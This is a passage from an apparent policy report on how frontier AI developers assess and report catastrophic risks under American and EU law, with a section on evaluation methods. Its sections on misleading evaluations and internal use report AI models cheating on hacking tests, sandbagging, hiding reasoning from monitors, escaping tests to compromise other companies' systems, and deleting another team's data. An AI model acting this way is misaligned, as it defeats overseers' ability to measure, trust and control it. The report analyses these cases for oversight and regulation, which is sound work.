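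The incident must also involve the model in one of the following ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight or intervention, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

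Under the exclusions, a developer need not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Those last words stop a developer from excusing its model on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same answer. The weapons provision lacks them. It requires help that is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a free open-weight model already makes the help public. SB 53 avoids this problem because its test is whether the help is expert-level. Congress could fix the problem by adding the words about foundation models to the weapons provision.

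The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover many military and intelligence uses. It does not exclude the activity of state or foreign governments. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, since such harm would already fall outside the definition.

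### Three invented cases

A developer runs a trial in which people with basic laboratory training try to complete the hardest steps in making a dangerous pathogen, using harmless substitutes. Most of those with the model succeed, and almost none of those with only a search engine do. This risk clearly falls inside the definition. It is foreseeable because the developer has just measured it, the model contributes materially, a single release of the pathogen could injure far more than 50 people, and helping with a biological weapon is a listed route. The model also worked out what each person had done wrong, which a textbook cannot do, so it would not help the developer much to argue that every fact the model used is in a textbook.

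If thousands of employers used a hiring tool built on a frontier model, and it marked down older applicants, the developer would clearly have no catastrophic risk to report. The bias might be illegal and could harm many people, but nobody would die, no property would be damaged, and the tool would do nothing on the list of routes. In Europe, the developer would at least have to consider whether this was a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

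**Disputed.** Before a model's release, testers conclude that a criminal gang could use it to find a flaw in widely used logistics software, then break into a hundred companies with an ordinary ransomware kit. The testers expect the attack to destroy $700 million in data and equipment and cause $600 million in lost business. A skilled person could find the same flaw without the model, but would need months instead of days.

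The total passes the threshold only if lost business counts as loss of property, which raises it from $700 million to $1.3 billion. The developer could also argue that a hundred break-ins are a hundred incidents, that the ransomware kit did the damage, and that a flaw in software is not a cyber weapon. An official could answer that one flaw made all the break-ins possible and that saving months of work is a material contribution. The text does not address whether lost business counts, but the official has a slightly better case on the other points.

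When a risk is borderline, the developer is the first to judge whether it must be reported, and has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to list the borderline risks they left out and explain each omission in a sentence or two. This would take little work, and officials would at least know what to ask about.

### Short lists and broad lists

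Supporters of a short list can argue that a duty to report on a risk is only as useful as the test for that risk. Testers know how to measure whether a model helps a novice with biology or breaks into a practice network. They can repeat the test on the next model, and a court can tell whether the developer ran it. Nobody has a comparable test for harm to "society as a whole", so a developer asked about it will probably write several cautious pages without committing to anything. Writing them also takes time from staff who would otherwise be testing for weapons risks. National security is a sensible place to start because mass-casualty attacks are hard to reverse and government has secret knowledge about weapons that companies lack.

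But the existing short lists do not follow this argument. Both American definitions include a model evading control, yet Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Lawmakers included loss of control because it could be terrible, and the same reasoning would justify including other risks that are hard to measure. Supporters of short lists can reply that one such exception is manageable but a dozen would not be.

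A broad list mainly protects against surprise, because a closed list of routes covers only what legislators could imagine when they wrote it. Suppose a model gives engineers at several power companies the same bad advice, the engineers follow it, and a blackout kills 200 people. The death toll would be four times the American threshold, but the risk would fit none of the routes, because there was no weapon, people made the decisions, and the model never evaded anyone's control.

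Slow harms are another reason for breadth. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, sort the risks into five areas:

- misuse and crime;
- the integrity of information;
- critical systems;
- social cognition and structure, which includes effects on jobs and education;
- catastrophic and existential risks.

They consider the first three the most pressing today because those already cause substantial harm, while the effects on jobs and education build up gradually. An American catastrophic-risk report could omit almost all of the gradual effects, because they don't occur as a single incident.

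The best reply is that developers often lack the relevant information. An employer knows whom its hiring tool rejected, and a school knows how its pupils are doing, but the firm that trained the underlying model usually knows neither. Employment, consumer and data-protection laws also already cover many harms to rights. These are good reasons not to demand a full social assessment from every developer, but there are some problems that only the developer can see. If ten thousand employers use the same model, each sees a few odd rejections, and only a test of the model itself is likely to find the common cause.

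On balance, Europe's combination is better than either approach alone. Developers must run demanding tests for a few named risks and also search for others, so officials can enforce the testing strictly and use the search as a source of warnings. The open search could become a formality. Regulators could guard against that by asking for specific findings and by adding a risk to the named list once testers can measure it reasonably well.

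### Reporting on AI used to develop AI

Automated AI research is the main contested addition. It means using AI systems to write training code, design and run experiments, or do other work of the people who build models. It fits poorly into the American definitions because faster research does not directly kill anyone. The fear is that it will make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the start of a feedback loop that leads to much faster progress, while others see people using better tools in fairly ordinary ways.

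Most of the evidence needed to settle this is inside the companies. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where it reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

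Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has given the most detailed description of what a regular report would contain. In August 2026, its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed filings modelled on the reports that listed companies make to American financial regulators. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change. In October 2026, ARI published a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

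Each filing would center on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work in each category of research. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement these. The filing would also describe human review. ARI asks whether people can step in before a system's work enters the wider research process, whether they have the information to check that work, and whether it arrives too fast for them to assess properly.

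A filing needs both the volume of work and the rate of review. In an invented example, AI agents make 50,000 changes to a developer's research code in spring, and staff examine 10% of them. In autumn the agents make 400,000 changes and staff examine 2%. Staff now check 8,000 changes instead of 5,000, but the number that nobody checks has risen from 45,000 to 392,000. If the developer reported only the number of reviews, its oversight would appear to have improved.

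*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls for standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. These would include facts about what limits progress, since faster coding may not help very much if, for example, each new model requires a long training run. They would also track the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. This information would help officials judge whether a runaway acceleration was likely and notice if one had begun.

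Developers' strongest objection is that such a report would reveal trade secrets, since a rival that learned which parts of the work AI now does well could copy the approach. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If the concern is that AI research will accelerate, publishing such information could make the problem worse.

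That argument is convincing against full publication, but much weaker against confidential reports to government. ARI proposes keeping the filings secret, exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and requiring public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Leaks and theft would still be possible, so a sensible form would cover how much work is automated and how it is checked, but not the methods.

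The measurement objection is harder to answer. In comments on OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist. The doubling METR estimated could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

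A reviewer with good access may still disagree with the developer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the risks from automated research, and METR reviewed that section using a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

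These problems are a strong objection to a law that would force a developer to stop when one number reaches a set level, but a weaker objection to collecting the numbers. A rough measure taken the same way every quarter can still show a sharp change, and regulators will not find out which measures work until they have some to compare. The word "autonomous" is the weak point, because a firm could have an employee approve a batch of experiments every hour and call all of them supervised. The regulator would have to define the term, and probably redefine it as research practices change.

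Officials also need people who can interpret the figures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop later models. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees. IFP, a think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

### Why internal use needs its own rule

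Automated research mostly happens before a model reaches any customer, and at that stage neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a report on the model. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer's own use does not count, even if the developer uses the model to run thousands of agents.

The risks of internal use also differ from those of a public product. A report written for a model's public release concentrates on how customers might misuse the model and on the filters that stop them. Inside the company, staff may use a version without those filters and give it access to training code, model weights or the systems that monitor other models. The main concerns are that the model will sabotage the company's work or escape supervision, or that an employee will misuse it. Testing whether the public version refuses customers' harmful requests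 provides very little evidence about these risks.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a security evaluation that OpenAI's researchers ran in summer 2026 without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. A law that applied only after a product launch would not have covered this danger to an outside company. After the incident, other developers looked for similar ones at their own firms and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

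Developers make many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them, so a full report on each would waste time. Reports on unreleased models would also reveal product plans. Both problems are manageable if reports are confidential and required only at important moments, such as when a developer first puts a substantially more capable model into wide internal use or gives a model significantly more freedom to act. Each report would cover what the model can do, what it has access to, which safeguards apply and who approved its use.

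Lawmakers have already accepted part of this argument. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June federal draft included a confidential channel for the same kind of risk. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. ARI would go further and define "deployment" to include internal use, so the same standards and examinations would apply from the day staff began to rely on a model. That is simpler than writing separate duties, but a regulator would still need different tests for models used internally.

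## Running evaluations and writing up the results

Once a developer knows which risks it has to report on, it must measure them in a way that people outside the company can check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for reporting such tests. It lists 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The researchers revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can meet it if the report gives readers enough detail to see the flaws.

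### One evaluation from start to finish

To find out whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how, and which part of the work the AI would make easier. One of STREAM's sample texts describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so a model that gave them PhD-level advice on it in plain language would be a concern.

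The developer then chooses harmless tasks that represent that barrier. In the STREAM example, the model reads a short description of a virology experiment and answers questions about what went wrong. The report should explain how well the questions represent the real problem. The sample text says that the questions leave out pathogens that people have used as weapons.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers use a version of the model that does not refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. They give it suitable tools, try several prompts and let it make repeated attempts. The highest effort setting does not always give the best results. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 changed the setting at which the model had done best on one test from "max effort" to "high", so a tester who tried only the top setting would have underestimated the model.

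A score of 65% means little until the developer compares it with something. In another of STREAM's samples, science undergraduates score 60%, and the developer has recorded in advance that it will treat anything lower as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score counts only as minor evidence that the model has the ability, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work. This is sensible, since failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing one. Comparing a model with its predecessor is cheaper than recruiting people, but it only measures change. OpenAI, for example, says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, which does not establish that either is safe enough.

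The developer tests the safeguards separately, on the product that customers will use. If it ran only one test, with safeguards on, a low score could mean either that the model knew nothing useful or that a filter had blocked its answers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. For requests about biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates don't measure how useful the models' help would have been.

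Finally, someone has to use judgement to infer a level of risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's November 2026 system card. Participants worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

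Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered it. His complaint is fair, because the estimated time saved has nearly doubled while feasibility has stayed low, and readers need to know which of the two would decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

### What the numbers can rule out

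Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 50 times and never succeeds. Its true success rate may still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, we look for the rate p at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

When a model never succeeds at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about three divided by the number of trials, so it takes about 300 trials without a success to bring the bound down to 1%. A report that gives the result as "0%" should also give the number of trials.

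Small success rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra, biology safeguards) | 25% | 95% |
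| 6.2% (Gemini 4 Neon, biology safeguards) | 47% | 99.8% |

With a single attempt, Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards look about twice as weak as GPT-6.2 Astra's. After a hundred, both have probably failed.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in its public attack competitions, and that 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had the same independent chance of success, nearly everyone who sent a hundred would have succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did, about a quarter. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill surely explains part of the difference. An average across all attackers therefore understates what a good one can do, and the table above would be wrong for almost any individual.

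Capability tests have the same problem. A developer may describe ten runs on each of five tasks as 50 trials. If the model fails a given task in the same way every time, there are only five independent results, and the upper bound on its success rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. An average success rate of 2% could also come from one task in fifty that the model always solves, in which case more attempts at the other 49 would still fail. Readers need the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

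Ordinary scores are uncertain too. On a test of 48 questions, a score of 55% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the developer had planned to rule out a dangerous ability at any score below 60%, this result would be inconclusive, because the margin extends above 60%.

### What an outsider needs to know

The following items cover most of what a reader needs to judge a result.

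| Item | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, and how it differs from the one on sale |
| Tools and budget | The prompts, software, time and computing power the model had |
| Attempts | The number of tasks, the runs per task, and whether the score is an average or the best run |
| Scoring | Who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
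| Baseline | Who the human participants were and what help they had, or which earlier model provides the comparison |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error, and results under other test conditions |
| Contamination | Whether the questions or answers could have been in the training data |
| Safeguards | Separate results with safeguards on and off |
| What would change the conclusion | The result that would have led to a different decision, and when the developer chose it |

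STREAM includes nearly all of these, but its summary checklist has no separate item for contamination. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows why it should have one. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, but it had also trained on the public test questions. The reported scores may well be sound, because they came from a semi-private set that was not in the training data, but a reader could not have judged this from the original description.

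Small changes to a test also matter. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a public set of questions about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers needed to know about the change because they could no longer compare the score with published results on the original version.

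For each STREAM criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. On the number of questions, for example, a report earns half a point for stating how many the model answered. To earn the full point, a developer that used only part of a longer test must also give the test's full length and explain how it chose the subset. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, even in the benchmark's own paper, because the standard is meant to put all the evidence in one place. To check the wording, McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two real reports using a near-final draft of the standard.

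Developers may object to the extra work, since safety teams often write these reports under tight launch deadlines. But McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. STREAM also lets developers redact hazardous details without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

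*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025 to find changes that would noticeably help readers. STREAM is still labelled version 1, and nothing seems to have replaced it. It does not fully cover trials with people or attacks by expert testers, which now provide some of the most important evidence. Much of it would apply to cyber tests with little change.

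### How an evaluation can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The usual signs in a report are a single prompt, one attempt per task, few tools, and no comparison between settings. Sometimes the developer acknowledges the problem. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the teams had significant operational trouble. Anthropic attributed this partly to its products and tools, and not necessarily to the model. With better tools, the same model might have saved the participants more time.

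A test is saturated when models already score close to the maximum. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability. The perfect score is only a lower limit on the model's ability, and a much stronger successor would get the same result. ExploitGym still leaves room to measure improvement. A report that relies on saturated tests gives very little evidence about how one model differs from the next.

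A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, or perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs when it shows no sign of suspecting a test, and in 0.5% when it does. If it shows signs of suspicion in 80% of runs, the average is 1.2%, but the rate in ordinary use could be closer to 4%. A report should therefore give the rate for each group of runs, along with the share of runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test.

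Developers often look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz discusses parts of the Mythos 5.2 card on how often the model mentions a grader and on its ability to be evasive. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and Android Central reported that GPT-6 Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it took the test for real work.

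Cheating, by contrast, can inflate a score. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of successful runs, compared with 3.4% in an earlier study. Telling the models not to cheat, with explicit penalties, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of them cheat more.

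A hacking score inflated by cheating errs on the side of caution, but it hides the trend in real skill, and the cheating is a risk in itself. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers when they compromised another AI company, Hugging Face, during the security evaluation of summer 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

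To find cheating at scale, the AI Security Institute had a language model read the full record of each run and flag prohibited actions. The institute checked this monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models about their behaviour is no substitute for this monitoring, because they often don't acknowledge that cheating is wrong. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models the institute tested had cheated, and that when testers asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

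Gray Swan measures how often models cheat on ordinary work rather than on hacking tests. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while InternetUA reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The total cannot be 125 runs, or five per scenario, because 4.1% of 125 is not a whole number. With 125 runs, a rate of 0.8% would be a single run, so readers need the real total before they can make much of the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between either figure and 62.8%.

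The wording of the instructions can also affect whether a model appears to cheat. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability", and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined the model's ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be luck. Reports on cheating should therefore include the exact instructions given to the model.

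The developer may also have tested something other than what it sells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. When those safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers therefore use several models and the filters that choose between them, and a test of one model does not cover the whole system.

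*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that safeguards lowered the previous version, Fable 5.1, by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. It adds that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the fallback model. An evaluation of the main model alone would have missed all of them. Anthropic also made plain mistakes, and had to correct figures that carried the name Mythos in three sections of its Fable 5 card.

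### Two cyber reports side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic released models with strong hacking abilities in late 2026. Their published results show that it is still difficult to compare two developers on the same risk.

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September) | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | ExploitBench 100%; ExploitGym 42.4% | CyScenarioBench 76.3%; CVE Rediscovery 89.6% |
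| Earlier model | Well above GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and 78.3% |
| Version on general sale | Astra, with exploit creation blocked at launch | Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards |
| Access to the full abilities | A group of testers first, then a wider programme for defenders | Organisations that pass a verification programme |
| Developer's conclusion | "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework | Advanced enough for misuse in wide-reaching cyberattacks |

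Anthropic and OpenAI report their main scores on different tests, so readers cannot use them to rank the models. Tests with the same name can also differ. Anthropic's results table lists 61% on CyScenarioBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a note, each laboratory's score comes from its own set of tasks. The 15-point gap between the two laboratories' scores could therefore reflect easier tasks or a better model. Running one or two identical tests, with the same tools and number of attempts, would help outsiders more than another private benchmark.

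Anthropic is clear about which version it tested. In its table, it names Mythos beside each cyber score, marks the Opus 5.5 scores "without safeguards", and states that models ran at their highest available effort unless otherwise noted. It gives no margins of error. Judging by its name, CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find software flaws already in a public catalogue. If so, readers also need to know whether the training data included descriptions of those flaws.

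OpenAI's conclusion is the more definite of the two. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, given test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical abilities. By launch, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach that level. Treating an ability as present when tests cannot rule it out is a good, cautious rule. Outsiders would still want to know which results led the company to replace its uncertainty with a firm rating, and whether it would have made the same decision if the model had scored 30% on ExploitGym.

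OpenAI also changed some of its alignment evaluations after launch. It added a note to the card on 22 September and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This is good practice because readers can see that the test changed and won't attribute a different score to a change in the model.

### Why a score is not yet a measure of risk

A benchmark score is evidence about one factor in the risk a model poses. That risk also depends on how many people try to do harm, how often they get past the safeguards, how much the model improves their chances, and how much damage they do if they succeed.

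Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon, and 5% of them get past its safeguards. For those 50 people, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model then adds about 0.0045 expected attacks a year, or roughly one every 220 years. If the safeguards failed half the time instead, the model would add ten times as many expected attacks, even though its capability scores would be the same. A rise in a benchmark score from 60% to 80% would presumably improve the attackers' chances, but nobody knows by how much. Estimates of how many people would try are also mostly guesswork.

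Even with a good estimate, a developer needs a stated limit to compare it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

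Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of a model's dangerous abilities with a measure of its safeguards, so that if an ability reaches a given level, the safeguards must meet a corresponding standard. For instance, a developer might commit that once its model beats science undergraduates at laboratory troubleshooting, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks on its biology safeguards will succeed. Outsiders could check this commitment, but showing that the developer had kept it would take about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes.

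## Filing reports and answering regulators' requests

Developers keep much of what they write about their models inside the company. Filing laws determine which documents the public sees, which go only to officials, and what officials can demand if something is missing. In Europe, officials receive a full confidential report and the public may get a summary. Under the American state laws, developers publish most of what they must disclose, so officials usually read the same edited version as the public.

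| Instrument | What the developer publishes | What it files with officials | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for firms that sign the Code of Practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, in some cases | Full framework; full model report before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report at release | Summaries of its assessments of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation |
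| New York, RAISE Act | Framework; transparency report | Ownership and business details | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework; transparency report | Ownership and business details | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (a bill) | Framework; transparency report | Registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | $1 million per violation per day |

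All five also require developers to report serious incidents.

### The European framework and model report

A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office two documents, one of which is its safety framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the framework must define measurable risk levels, the protections planned for each level, and the points at which the firm will run tests. It must also estimate when the firm's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. This estimate may be the most useful part for a short-staffed regulator, because it gives some warning before a model gains a dangerous ability.

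The other document is the model report, which the developer submits before release and updates as the risks change. It describes how the developer identified and analysed each risk, how the model behaves, what outside evaluators did, and which safeguards apply.

If a developer realises on Monday 4 January 2027 that a training run will pass the European compute threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it does so on 18 January, it must confirm its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, by 22 February. It must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch, so a developer that used all the time available could not release the model in Europe before 1 March, and would have to submit the model report by then. A developer that already had a framework could release its model much sooner.

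Signatories also keep a technical file on each general-purpose model, covering its design, training data, computing power and energy use. Companies that build products on the model can get the information they need from this file within 14 days. The AI Office receives information from the file only if it asks.

The public is entitled to much less information than regulators. Developers have to publish summaries of their framework and model report only where publication helps to reduce risk, and they are exempt if the model qualifies as at least as safe as an earlier one. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 need not comply with the EU AI Act for those models until August 2027.

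### Firms that do not sign, and the power to demand documents

Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A firm that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission offered signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that other firms compare their own measures with those in the code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. Officials will probably use the code as a checklist even for firms that choose their own format.

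Those requests rest on Article 91 of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to demand the documents that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the firm first, and the Act's panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines. The power is broad, since a proper risk assessment touches most of what a developer does. But the Commission has to connect each question to a duty in the Act, so it could not use Article 91 for a general survey of the industry.

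Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to firms with turnover of €500 million or less. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can also fine a firm for false, incomplete or misleading replies, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. If a firm does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the firm risks a fine if it ignores that one too, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A developer that is unsure of a figure would therefore do better to explain the uncertainty or ask for more time than to send a confident guess.

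### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

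Some questions concerned copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that these went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She also confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

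- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including through physical security;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission did not write to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It kept the recipients' names secret at first. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, described the requests as a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations.

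Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, found the requests less simple than their title suggested. The AI Office had been very cooperative before August, but it now assumed that each firm had already checked whether its model was covered and whether it posed systemic risk, drafted its documents, and appointed a representative. It also assumed that the firm had signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. A firm that started this work only after receiving a request was therefore late. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain security.

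Firms that cooperate voluntarily can still receive formal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents about incidents in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen named both companies in an October interview and added that several Chinese firms had received binding requests.

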